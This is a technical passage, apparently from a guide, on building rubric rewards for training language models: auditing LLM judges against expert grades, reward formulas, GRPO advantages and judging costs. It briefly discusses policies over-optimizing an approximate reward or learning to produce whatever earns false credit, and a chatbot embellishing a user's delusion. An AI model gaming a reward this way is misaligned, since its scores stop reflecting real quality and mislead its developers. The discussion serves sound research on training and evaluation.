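A rubric drawn from a well-written introduction can become outdated during a single training project, even though the introduction itself remains a good example for years. After one round of training, Meta's model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, up from 8.1. The team then derived a second set of rubrics by comparing the expert originals with the new model's output. The untrained model scored 10.4 on these, while the newly trained one scored only 7.0. Training had corrected some faults and introduced others that the first rubrics didn't cover. A second round of training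 on both sets brought the score on the newer rubrics back to 10.4.

Expert grades also go out of date, because the policy may no longer write the kind of responses that were graded. Ye and Benton (2026) address this in a method for subjects where experts can grade only a few outputs. They train the policy against an approximate reward until it begins to over-optimize, meaning that further gains in reward no longer bring better work. They then collect new expert feedback, update the reward and continue training.

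Golden data can also go out of date. A new treatment guideline may make a correct reference answer wrong, and a rubric based on that answer would then penalize up-to-date advice. Goldfarb and colleagues, who began with AI news reporting, aim to keep about 65 percent of their test prompts fixed so that they can compare results over time, and to replace the rest as the subject changes. They don't publish the prompts, because companies could then train their models to do well on them.

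How many items developers need depends on how they will use them. Meta's 52 sections were enough to revise its rubric-writing instructions because the lessons were general ones, such as not rewarding an introduction for summarizing the whole paper. They would have been too few to teach a judge the facts of a medical specialty.

An audit set usually has to be larger. If a judge agrees with experts on 85 of 100 randomly chosen items, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 78 to 92 percent. With 300 items at the same rate, the range narrows to about 81 to 89 percent. Rare mistakes are the hardest to rule out. If experts check 100 random verdicts and find no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, they would have to check about 3,000 verdicts and find none.

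## Checking the judge against expert grades

In an audit set, the experts and the judge each decide whether a response meets each criterion. When they differ, the judge has either given false credit, by marking a criterion as met when the experts did not, or missed credit that the experts gave. The simplest summary is agreement, the percentage of criteria on which their verdicts match, but it can be high even for a judge that ignores the response.

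### Agreement, kappa and macro F1

Suppose experts grade 1,000 criteria and mark 770 as met and 230 as unmet. This is a realistic proportion, since physicians marked 77.0 percent of criteria as met in the HealthBench grades that Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed. A judge that marks everything as met agrees with these experts 77 percent of the time. A second judge does read the responses, and recognizes 90 percent of the met criteria and 60 percent of the unmet ones:

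| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: met | 693 | 77 | 770 |
| Experts: unmet | 92 | 138 | 230 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

The second judge agrees with the experts on 693 + 138 = 831 criteria, or 83.1 percent, which is only about six points better than marking every criterion as met. Its missed credit rate is 77 out of 770, or 10 percent, and its false credit rate is 92 out of 230, or 40 percent. Dividing the same 92 errors by the 785 criteria that the judge marked as met gives only 12 percent, so readers should check which total a paper has used.

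Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same numbers of met and unmet verdicts at random. Here it is 0.77 × 0.785 + 0.23 × 0.215, or about 0.654, so kappa is (0.831 − 0.654) / (1 − 0.654), or about 0.51. Kappa is 0 for the judge that marks everything as met, because its observed and chance agreement are both 0.77. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and those above 0.80 are "almost perfect".

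Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, met and unmet. The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of times the judge gave it correctly, divided by that doubled number plus all the judge's errors. The second judge gets 1,386 / 1,555, or 0.89, on met criteria and 276 / 445, or 0.62, on unmet ones, for a macro F1 of about 0.76. The judge that marks everything as met gets 0.87 and 0, for a macro F1 of 0.44. Zheng and colleagues follow HealthBench in using this measure because it gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the common one.

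Kappa also depends on how many criteria the responses meet. If the experts had marked 950 of the 1,000 criteria as met, a judge with the same 90 and 60 percent rates would have a kappa of only 0.29. So a lower kappa on a new set of responses doesn't always mean the judge has become less accurate.

As with the 77 percent judge, a high rate of agreement with experts can be misleading when most of the responses being graded are good. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the median expert rating for fluency was 5 out of 5 for 86 percent of 1,600 news summaries. A judge that always gave a 5 would have matched the experts on that 86 percent, while the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 matched them on only 13 and 25 percent. Yet the two models' unrounded scores tended to rise and fall with the experts' ratings (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30).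 That makes them more useful than the constant judge for training with GRPO, which learns nothing when every response gets the same score.

### Agreement among experts as the yardstick

Developers usually compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other, because no judge can agree with two experts who disagree. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams, treats the kappa of 0.82 between its two human reviewers as the practical ceiling. On the same 200 verdicts, the judge reached 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other. Most of its errors were false credit, which the paper describes as preferable in a benchmark that ranks models. False credit is probably the more harmful error in training, because the policy can learn to produce more of whatever earns it.

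*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the comparison to decide whether to accept a judge. Three senior physicians graded responses to 159 clinical items, and their majority vote became the reference. The judge passes if its macro F1 is at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95 percent confidence interval includes the physicians' average. The interval is wider when the sample is small, so a mediocre judge could meet the second condition if it is tested on too few items.

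Measured agreement also depends on which expert opinion the judge is compared with. A review of medical judges, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found agreement with experts of 66 to 96 percent across 13 studies, with a median of 83 percent. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority only 51 percent of the time. The average of several experts is easier to match than a single expert, because individual quirks partly cancel out. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) therefore holds out one human rater and compares both that person and the judge with the average of the others. Otherwise, a judge can appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other.

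A judge that passes a fair comparison may still be wrong. Two physicians with a kappa of 0.8 may make mistakes on different replies, while a judge may make the same mistake every time, such as accepting "get help right away" as advice to call an ambulance. Scattered errors partly cancel out over a training run, but a consistent error keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. Running the judge again won't expose a consistent error. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2 percent of criteria across eight runs, which shows consistency but not correctness. *Rubricon* tested correctness by comparing the verdicts with expert grades on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs. Even this kind of test will miss an error if the experts and the judge share the same mistaken belief.

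### Clinical tests on suicide risk and psychosis

VERA-MH is a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) tests the benchmark's judge against clinicians employed by Spring Health, where Bentley also works. The team simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and language models playing users. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. The most serious rating was "high potential for harm".

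The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. The clinicians' alpha among themselves was 0.77. GPT-4o, the main judge, reached 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus. The higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o was more reliable than a clinician, because the consensus was easier to agree with than individual clinicians were. When the team added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

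The overall figures are also a poor guide to how well a judge recognizes the most dangerous replies. The clinicians' consensus gave 106 ratings of high potential for harm. Of the four judges tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha, 0.82, but it recognized only 82 of the 106, or 77 percent. GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and recognized 90, or 85 percent. The differences between the judges are small for a sample of this size, but a developer who chose by alpha alone would have picked the judge that missed the most high-harm ratings. The results also come from an earlier version of the benchmark.

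*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes et al., 2026) tested LLM judges on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The team turned published case descriptions into 16 messages and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people judged all 64 replies on seven yes-or-no criteria, which the team developed with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists. The two raters agreed with a kappa of 0.80 across 448 pairs of judgments, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus. Kappa with that consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi.

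Agreement varied much more between criteria than between judges. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. The majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, which is an important kind of failure. When one user described green shadows trying to steal magical powers, the chatbot Llama suggested a "physical or metaphysical" barrier against them. A judge with a good overall kappa could still be unreliable on such replies.

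The two raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the 0.75 measures agreement with informed laypeople. The criteria are also open to dispute because they classify a chatbot challenging a delusion as unsafe, while Reese and colleagues cite guidance that encourages clinicians to help patients re-evaluate their beliefs. There may be good reasons for a different rule for chatbots, but a high kappa can't show that the rule is correct.

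In both VERA-MH and *Autorubric*, agreement was lower on some stronger models' responses. With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha against the clinicians' consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. Favoritism toward its own replies probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the clinicians also agreed with each other most on the GPT-4o conversations. In *Autorubric*, two judges had a kappa of 0.65 on reports from the weakest of three research systems and 0.40 on reports from the strongest. Part of that drop may occur because kappa depends on the proportion of criteria met. Still, developers who audit a judge only on responses from before training could overestimate how well it will grade later ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sampled 100 responses from different stages of the training run. The training judge agreed with human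 verdicts on 89.3 percent of 664 criteria, with a kappa of 0.76, though the human graders were two of the paper's authors.

### Rewording criteria and the flip test

The easiest way to improve a judge is often to change the rubric, for example by adding the correct answer to a criterion that checks a fact. Mehta and colleagues also describe a test that Surge runs on every criterion before using it. The criterion's writer grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the writer looks for ambiguous wording and revises it. The writer then edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too.

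In one case, a criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The author then specified that the criterion meant poetic alliteration, the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. After that, the judge assessed both versions of the poem correctly.

The second half of the test catches a judge that marks everything as met. In the stroke example, the author could change "Call an ambulance now" to "Get help right away". A judge that marks the instruction to call emergency services as met in both versions fails the test. But one edited response covers only one way of missing the criterion. A judge could correctly reject "Get help right away" and still wrongly accept an answer that mentions an ambulance only as something to consider if the symptoms return. The flip test is good for finding badly worded criteria, but it can't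 replace an audit on many real responses.

Longer instructions can bring a judge closer to human ratings, but they don't always help. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models with a short rubric and with the full guidelines that human raters had used to rate online shopping chatbots. With the short rubric for toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54 with the human ratings, partly because it reversed the scale. The full guidelines raised this to 0.64. They improved agreement on toxicity for all four models, but had mixed effects on ratings of bias and personalization.

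### Graded examples, reasoning and fine-tuning

Some of what experts mean by a criterion is easier to show than to write down. Expert-graded responses, in the judge's prompt or its training data, show which responses the experts thought met the criterion and which they thought fell short.

Janusko and colleagues left the judge's own parameters unchanged and trained only 32 extra input vectors, which work like a prompt but don't correspond to any words. Training on 9,615 human-rated chatbot replies improved agreement with people over the short rubric for all four models on all three qualities. After training, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 agreed with people better than two larger commercial judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, did with the short rubric. These results somewhat overstate the improvement, because the team reported the better of two training variants on the test set. On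 a different dataset, the trained judges agreed less with people about toxicity, though still more than they did without training. A judge tuned on shopping conversations may have learned the habits of one group of raters along with the general idea of toxicity.

An expert's grade also leaves out the reasoning behind it, which is slow and expensive to record. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to reconstruct it. They had a language model reason toward a rating several times and kept only the reasoning that ended in the rating people had given. Fine-tuning open judges on these explanations improved their agreement with human ratings, and so did using the explanations to write clearer guidelines for commercial judges. But the explanations may not match the raters' own reasons. If a rater gave a story a 2 for its dull characters, an explanation that arrived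 at a 2 because of the abrupt ending would also be kept. For a medical judge, it would be safer to have physicians write out their reasons, at least for disputed cases.

### What statistical rescaling can fix

Rescaling a judge's scores to the human scale can correct general leniency, but the Upwork study found that it doesn't improve how the judge ranks responses.

Mukherjee and colleagues reached a similar result on answers to health questions in three Indian languages. Fine-tuning three open judges on human ratings made them use a wider range of scores but only slightly raised their average correlation with those ratings, from 0.08 to 0.13. The researchers then gave one of the trained judges, a 24-billion-parameter model, human-rated examples to use while scoring. Its correlation reached 0.18, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.12. Rescaling the trained judge's scores to human ratings never reproduced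 this gain, so the improvement depended on the examples. The result comes from only one model, and a correlation of 0.18 is far too weak to rely on for health advice.

Rescaling works better when the judge supplies more detailed information. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) convert a rubric into a fixed checklist and require the judge to cite evidence from the text for its decisions. They then fit the checklist results to human scores on 200 examples. When GPT-4o-mini read the rubric and scored student essays directly, its agreement with human graders was 0.46 in weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Rescaling those scores raised kappa to 0.54, and the full method reached 0.71.

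The comparison slightly favors the full method because its statistical model could weight several traits of an essay differently, while the simple judge gave only one number per essay. Using several traits also let the full method change the ranking of the essays. On summaries, the full method had a small advantage with 200 human-scored examples (0.40 against 0.37), but it did worse than the rescaled simple judge with 100.

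### Panels of judges

Developers can also combine several judges by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. In the psychosis study, the majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74, about the same as Gemini alone (0.75), possibly because the two weaker judges outvoted Gemini on some criteria.

A developer without expert grades might take agreement within the panel as a sign of accuracy. Mukherjee and colleagues tested that assumption with five judges and three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Their correlations were:

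| What the raters scored | Between judges | Between people | Between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality, with checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On the last two, which the paper classes as subjective, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 and 66 percent as high as people's agreement with each other. The judges apparently applied a common standard of quality that the human raters did not share. Averaging more judges brought the scores closer to the human ones, but each addition helped less. The team projected that even an unlimited panel of similar judges would match the human scores less closely than a single held-out person did. On task quality, two judges were enough to match a held-out person.

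Expert grades can make a panel more useful by showing how much to trust each member. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared full panels with panels of only the most accurate judges on four benchmarks with known answers. When Li used some of the answers to adjust the panel's confidence, the full panel usually gave better estimates of the probability that an answer was correct. A judge that is right 30 percent of the time on two-way choices can be as informative as one that is right 70 percent of the time, because the developer can reverse its votes. Li's argument for using the full panel assumes that judges err independently, though the full panel kept its advantage in tests without closely related judges. Labeled answers can reveal a bias in the panel, but they can't add a consideration that every judge ignores. For a subjective criterion, a few more hours of expert grading may help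 more than another judge.

### Rubrics and the size of the judge

Training requires a huge number of verdicts, so developers want the smallest judge that is good enough. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics make small judges more usable. They took 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had a language model make each one worse, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. People checked that the altered answers were worse. Judges of different sizes then scored both versions from 1 to 10, with and without a rubric for the prompt. Every judge gave the approved answer the higher score more often when it had the rubric, and the smaller judges improved most.

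This was probably an easier task than grading during training. The altered answers had deliberate faults, while a policy's responses to one prompt may differ in ways that even a physician finds hard to rank. Rubrics written with a reference answer also had an advantage if, as seems likely, the reference was the same approved answer that was supposed to win. Rubrics written without a reference answer still did better than no rubric, but by a smaller margin.

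Gunjal and colleagues then used four judges to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts. The policies' scores were:

| Judge used in training | With rubrics | Without rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The smallest judge, with 7 billion parameters, gained the most from rubrics, 4.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter judge gained only 0.1. With rubrics, the smallest judge also produced a better policy than the two larger Qwen judges. It is hard to see why it would beat a judge twice its size from the same family, so differences of a point or two here may be chance. The results still suggest that a rubric can make up for much of what a small judge lacks, perhaps because checking for a stated fact takes less medical knowledge than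 deciding what a good answer should contain.

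## Turning verdicts into a reward and training on it

A judge that goes through a rubric returns a list of ones and zeros, but GRPO needs one number per response. Developers have several formulas for converting the list into that number. The formula determines how much a criterion that an expert labeled "essential" counts in training, although GRPO cancels some of the differences between formulas.

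### Formulas for the reward

The usual choice is the normalized weighted sum. If criterion j has weight w_j, and the verdict c_j is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

This formula produced the scores for the stroke replies. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total weight to make rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Lost points are easy to trace and the weights are easy to change, but somebody has to choose the weights. Gunjal and colleagues chose one by hand for each category, and they concede that fixed weighted sums can be brittle.

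The version with negative weights, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe for HealthBench Professional, subtracts points for errors and counts only the positive weights in the denominator:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ (positive w_j)

A refusal then earns nothing for the errors it avoids, and a reply with a serious mistake can score below zero.

The signs of pitfall weights are easy to get wrong, though. Two of Gunjal and colleagues' example pitfall criteria have a weight of −1. In the chemistry example, the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, so a response that avoids the mistake meets the criterion and would lose a point. The medical criterion begins "Does not mention the risks", so a response meets it by leaving the risks out, and the negative weight is correct. In weighted-sum training, Gunjal and colleagues gave every pitfall a weight of +0.9, which suits the chemistry criterion but, read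 literally, rewards the omission in the medical one. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, a study from Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a separate judge prompt for pitfalls. The judge answers whether the response makes the mistake, and the program converts a "no" into credit.

Surge's formula separates three classes of criteria:

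r = (share of required criteria met) + α × (share of bonus criteria met) − β × (share of penalty criteria violated)

The reward averages each class of criteria separately, so adding more bonus criteria doesn't raise the total that bonuses can contribute. Suppose a rubric has 16 required criteria, four bonus criteria and two penalties, with a bonus weight α of 0.2 and a penalty weight β of 0.5. Each required criterion is worth 0.0625, each bonus adds 0.05, and each violated penalty subtracts 0.25, as much as four required criteria are worth. For the training run on ComplexConstraints, Mehta and colleagues set α and β to zero and made every criterion required, so that run didn't test the bonus and penalty terms.

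They kept partial credit, which matters more. Under their reward, a response that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores well above one that meets 15. If only perfect responses were rewarded, both would score zero, and so would nearly every response from a small model. Even the best of the 18 models on the public ComplexConstraints leaderboard in June 2026 met every criterion on only 40.4 percent of tasks.

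The last option is to have the judge combine the criteria itself. It reads the response and the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to between 0 and 1. This takes one judge call per response and no hand-picked weights. The judge can also account for things that a sum ignores, such as two criteria that overlap or an error that ruins an otherwise complete answer. However, the rating doesn't show which criteria lowered the score.

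Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results in medicine and science with this holistic score, though they leave the choice between it and the weighted sum to practitioners. In a related test, they removed the category labels from the rubrics, and the policy scored 38.8 percent on HealthBench, compared with 37.2 percent with the labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent. The breadth of the rubric apparently mattered more than the relative importance of its items, possibly in part because of how GRPO uses rewards.

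### One group of replies through GRPO

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the man whose father may be having a stroke. Reply A only tells him to call an ambulance. Reply B also tells him to note when the symptoms began. Reply C tells him to "get help right away", to note the time, and to hurry because some treatments work only in the first hours, but it also suggests an aspirin. Reply D fully satisfies the rubric.

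| Reply | Ambulance (1.0) | Time noted (0.7) | Treatment window (0.3) | No aspirin (0.9) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | unmet | unmet | met | 0.655 | −0.27 |
| B | met | met | unmet | met | 0.897 | 0.68 |
| C | unmet | met | met | unmet | 0.345 | −1.50 |
| D | met | met | met | met | 1.000 | 1.09 |

The advantage says how far a reply is above or below the rest of its group:

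advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean reward is 0.724 and the standard deviation is 0.252, so reply A gets (0.655 − 0.724) / 0.252, or about −0.27. GRPO then makes the tokens of B and D more likely and those of A and C less likely. In the runs by Yazdani and colleagues, two safeguards keep the change small. The incentive to change a token's probability disappears once it has moved 20 percent in the favored direction, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from its starting model.

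Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so Reply C's sensible advice about noting the time becomes less likely along with its bad advice about aspirin. The policy never receives the verdicts, only the number computed from them. It has to learn that the ambulance matters from many groups, in which replies that mention one tend to score higher than replies that don't. Mehta and colleagues therefore overstate what this kind of reward conveys when they say that rubrics give the optimizer targeted feedback on which aspects of a task need work.

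If the judge accepts "get help right away" as advice to call an ambulance, reply C gains the essential criterion, its reward rises to 0.690, and it overtakes reply A. The four advantages become −1.08, 0.60, −0.84 and 1.32. Reply A hasn't changed, but the update now discourages it about four times as strongly as before, and more strongly than C, which recommends aspirin and never mentions an ambulance. C is still below the group average, so this one mistake wouldn't train the policy to imitate it. But if the other two replies had been refusals, C would have had the highest reward of the four, and the update would have reinforced it.

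Comparing replies within a group also makes the choice between credit and penalty less important. If the aspirin criterion subtracts 0.9 for the error instead of adding 0.9 for avoiding it, the original rewards become 0.50, 0.85, 0.05 and 1.00, but the advantages are the same as in the table. Yazdani and colleagues prove more generally that, if ε is negligible, adding a constant to every reward in a group or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. A refusal's unearned 0.31 for not recommending aspirin therefore does no harm in GRPO, because every reply that avoids the error gets the same credit. Penalties still make a reported score easier to interpret, and they do change training if the developer rounds negative rewards up to zero.

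The rule applies to Surge's formula too. Mehta and colleagues say that bonus criteria add reward without punishing omissions, and that penalties punish violations without rewarding avoidance. But under GRPO, a reply that omits a bonus earned by other replies in its group is still at a disadvantage, so in practice α and β work as weights.

If all four replies have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens when every reply passes everything or every reply fails everything. How often it happens depends on how often the policy itself succeeds, so Surge's trial runs with a strong model are only a rough guide for the 4-billion-parameter model that Mehta and colleagues trained. Partial credit makes exact ties less common. Yazdani and colleagues, who used eight responses per prompt and a weighted sum, found equal rewards in 5.8 percent of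 pairs on medical prompts and 20.6 percent on science prompts.

A criterion that every reply in a group meets, or that every reply misses, likewise adds the same amount to all the rewards and has no effect on the advantages. Across three policies and four datasets, Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52 and 81 percent of criteria got the same verdict for every reply in a group. Even a criterion that an expert weights ten times as heavily as any other won't influence training if the policy never meets it.

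Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates small differences. Suppose all four replies meet the three most important criteria and only one explains the treatment window. That reply gets an advantage of 1.73, larger than any in the table, even though the treatment-window criterion has the smallest weight. The advantage would be the same if the weight were 1.0. Weights matter only when replies differ on several criteria, which may help explain why removing the labels made so little difference in Gunjal and colleagues' results. In a group that should have been tied, wrongly crediting one reply with meeting a criterion supplies the entire training signal.

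### Prompting a judge or training a reward model

The judge in this example is an existing model that a developer prompts and keeps frozen, so its parameters don't change during the run. Developers need no training data to set up such a judge, and the standard stays fixed while the policy is learning, but so do the judge's mistakes. Mehta and colleagues cite Meta's AdvancedIF project, in which a judge fine-tuned to check rubrics reached an F1 score of 0.728 against human verdicts, compared with 0.515 for a judge that was only prompted.

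Both of those judges need someone to supply a rubric. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) address the case where developers have many comparisons between responses but no rubrics. They show a language model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and have it write a rubric that explains the preference. The rubric combines hard rules, such as a length limit stated in the prompt, with broader principles, such as keeping a consistent tone. The same model then uses the rubric to choose between the two responses, and the team discards the cases where it picks the rejected one. On the remaining data, they train one model to write a rubric from the prompt alone and a second to predict which of two responses is better, given that rubric.

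One test prompt asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The OpenRubrics generator made the limit a hard rule, and the judge model paired with it chose the response that met the limit. Two other reward models chose a longer response that broke it. The two trained OpenRubrics models averaged 70.1 on a set of tests that involve picking the better of two responses. Their 8-billion-parameter base model scored 57.7 when Liu and colleagues only prompted it to write rubrics and judge responses.

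Experts have no part in this process. For the medical and science prompts, two existing reward models ranked the responses, so a medical rubric reflects what those models ranked highly. The filter can't correct their errors, because it discards rubrics that lead to a different choice from theirs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may inherit biases from the models and datasets used to produce them.

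The two OpenRubrics models learn separately by imitating examples, and neither adapts to the other. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, describes Rubric-ARM, a method that aims to change that. Both models again start by imitating examples, but are then trained in turns with GRPO. The method first holds the rubric generator fixed and rewards the judge for choosing the response that the data marks as better. It then holds the judge fixed and rewards the generator when its rubric leads the judge to that choice, and repeats the cycle.

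Training the judge before the generator matters because a weak judge can choose wrongly even with a good rubric, which would make the generator's reward mostly noise. Training the generator first lowered the average on the same tests from 74.8 to 72.4. In either order, the generator is rewarded whenever the judge picks the labeled answer, whatever the reason. If the people or models that chose the labels tended to prefer long responses, a criterion that demands "thorough detail" would earn a reward whether or not an expert would have written it.

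Because the Rubric-ARM judge can only compare responses, the policy writes a baseline response during training by always choosing the most likely token. The judge compares each sampled response with this baseline twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for the response it reads first. Two wins give a reward of 1, one win gives 0.5 and none gives 0. With only three values, ties should be more common than with a long rubric, and if every response in a group wins both comparisons, their rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal.

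A developer whose experts have already written rubrics needs neither generator. A prompted judge is enough, or one fine-tuned on expert grades if an audit shows that prompting isn't sufficient. OpenRubrics makes sense when the developer already has comparisons and the prompts are too numerous and varied for experts to cover. It requires only ordinary fine-tuning, and the developer can store and reuse each rubric. Rubric-ARM adds reinforcement learning for two models and improves the average by another 4.7 points. The extra training is easier to justify if the resulting reward model will serve many training runs, especially since it also runs faster. Xu and colleagues report that it takes 33.5 seconds for 100 test prompts, compared with 105 for the OpenRubrics models, which write longer rubrics.

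Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general commercial model, was more accurate than either in the same tests. It averaged 78.5, while Rubric-ARM averaged 76.2 even when Xu and colleagues took a majority vote of five judgments. A better reason than accuracy to train a small reward model is that it is cheap to run and stays under the developer's control. These averages measure agreement with preference labels, so a specialist might still reject the rubrics.

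### What a weighted sum loses

Reply C has the same reward, 0.345, as reply E, the earlier one that advises calling an ambulance but also recommends aspirin. A physician would be unlikely to consider the two equally good, but their equal rewards give GRPO no basis for favoring either.

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with a method they call Rubric Response Theory. It borrows from item response theory, which examiners use because some questions are harder than others and some separate strong students from weak ones more sharply. The method treats each response as having an unknown overall quality, z, and each criterion as a test question:

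P(criterion met) = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The difficulty, b, is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination, a, measures how steeply that chance rises with quality. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts, pulled slightly toward the average to keep it from becoming extreme.

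Under this model, surprising verdicts count most. If a response had a 10 percent chance of meeting a criterion, meeting it moves the estimate nine times as much as missing it would, and the reverse holds at 90 percent. This depends on the choice of Φ. With the logistic function that preference models use, difficulty doesn't affect the order of the responses, and the method again ranks them by a sum weighted by discrimination.

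A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so it can handle rubrics it hasn't seen. After each training step, it also learns from the latest verdicts, because criteria become easier as the policy improves. Its predictions of difficulty are only moderately good: their rank correlations with the observed difficulty are 0.38 to 0.48.

Yazdani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on four datasets, with one training run per condition. Averaged over the datasets, the model trained on the new reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained with GRPO on the weighted sum. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, so the gain may not carry over to other models. POW3R, a simpler method that keeps the human weights but raises them for criteria on which the current responses differ, achieved about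 half of the 1.7-point gain.

The effect on length was more consistent. In all 12 combinations of policy and dataset, the typical response was shorter than with the weighted sum. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, median length grew by 22 percent during training, compared with 134 percent with the weighted sum, while the scores were almost the same. Shorter answers that meet as many criteria are perhaps a better reason to try the method than the 1.7 points.

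The method has a serious drawback for medicine because the experts' weights no longer enter the reward. Suppose the ambulance and aspirin criteria are easy (b = −1), noting the time is of medium difficulty (b = 0), explaining the treatment window is hard (b = 1), and all four criteria discriminate equally well (a = 1). Reply C then gets a reward of −0.18 and reply E gets −0.77. This breaks the tie in favor of reply C, which never mentions an ambulance. A high enough discrimination for the ambulance criterion would reverse the order. However, discrimination measures how well a criterion separates good responses from bad ones, not how much harm follows when a response fails it.

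The model also assumes that better responses are more likely to meet every criterion. This is reasonable when a rubric lists facts, but less so when it requires both full detail and brevity. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with such trade-offs may need more than one measure of quality.

### The cost of judging

Each training step in the study by Yazdani and colleagues used 32 prompts with eight responses each, 256 in all, and the team sent GPT-5.5 a separate request for every criterion. On medical prompts with weighted-sum rewards, each step averaged 7,716 requests and about 11 million input tokens. The medical policy in their final evaluation came from step 120, so at that rate training it took more than 900,000 verdicts.

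Judging was also the slowest part of training. A typical medical step took 2,274 seconds, including 460 for the policy to write its responses and 1,451 for the judge to grade them. The set-up handled only eight requests at a time, so a developer with more capacity could shorten the wait but would not reduce the cost. The same step would take 256 calls with a holistic judge, or 512 with a Rubric-ARM judge, which would also need 32 rubrics and 32 baseline responses.

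More than half of the criteria give every response in a group the same verdict, so most verdicts have no effect on a weighted-sum reward, but it is hard to know which criteria to skip before judging them. Yazdani and colleagues use a technique from computerized exams that choose each question based on the answers so far. After each criterion, their program updates its estimate of every response's quality and selects the next criterion that should reveal the most about the group. Judging only half of the criteria this way cut requests by 49 percent and the time per step by 24 to 29 percent. The resulting policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the weighted sum of all verdicts. Using the weighted sum with a random half of the criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points.

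The selection favors criteria that a response has about an even chance of meeting, because those verdicts are the least predictable. A criterion about a dangerous error that 99 replies in 100 avoid ranks near the bottom, so the program would often leave it unchecked, and the one reply that recommends aspirin could go unpenalized. Developers who use the selection in a medical setting could have the judge check such criteria every time.

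## How a training reward differs from a benchmark score

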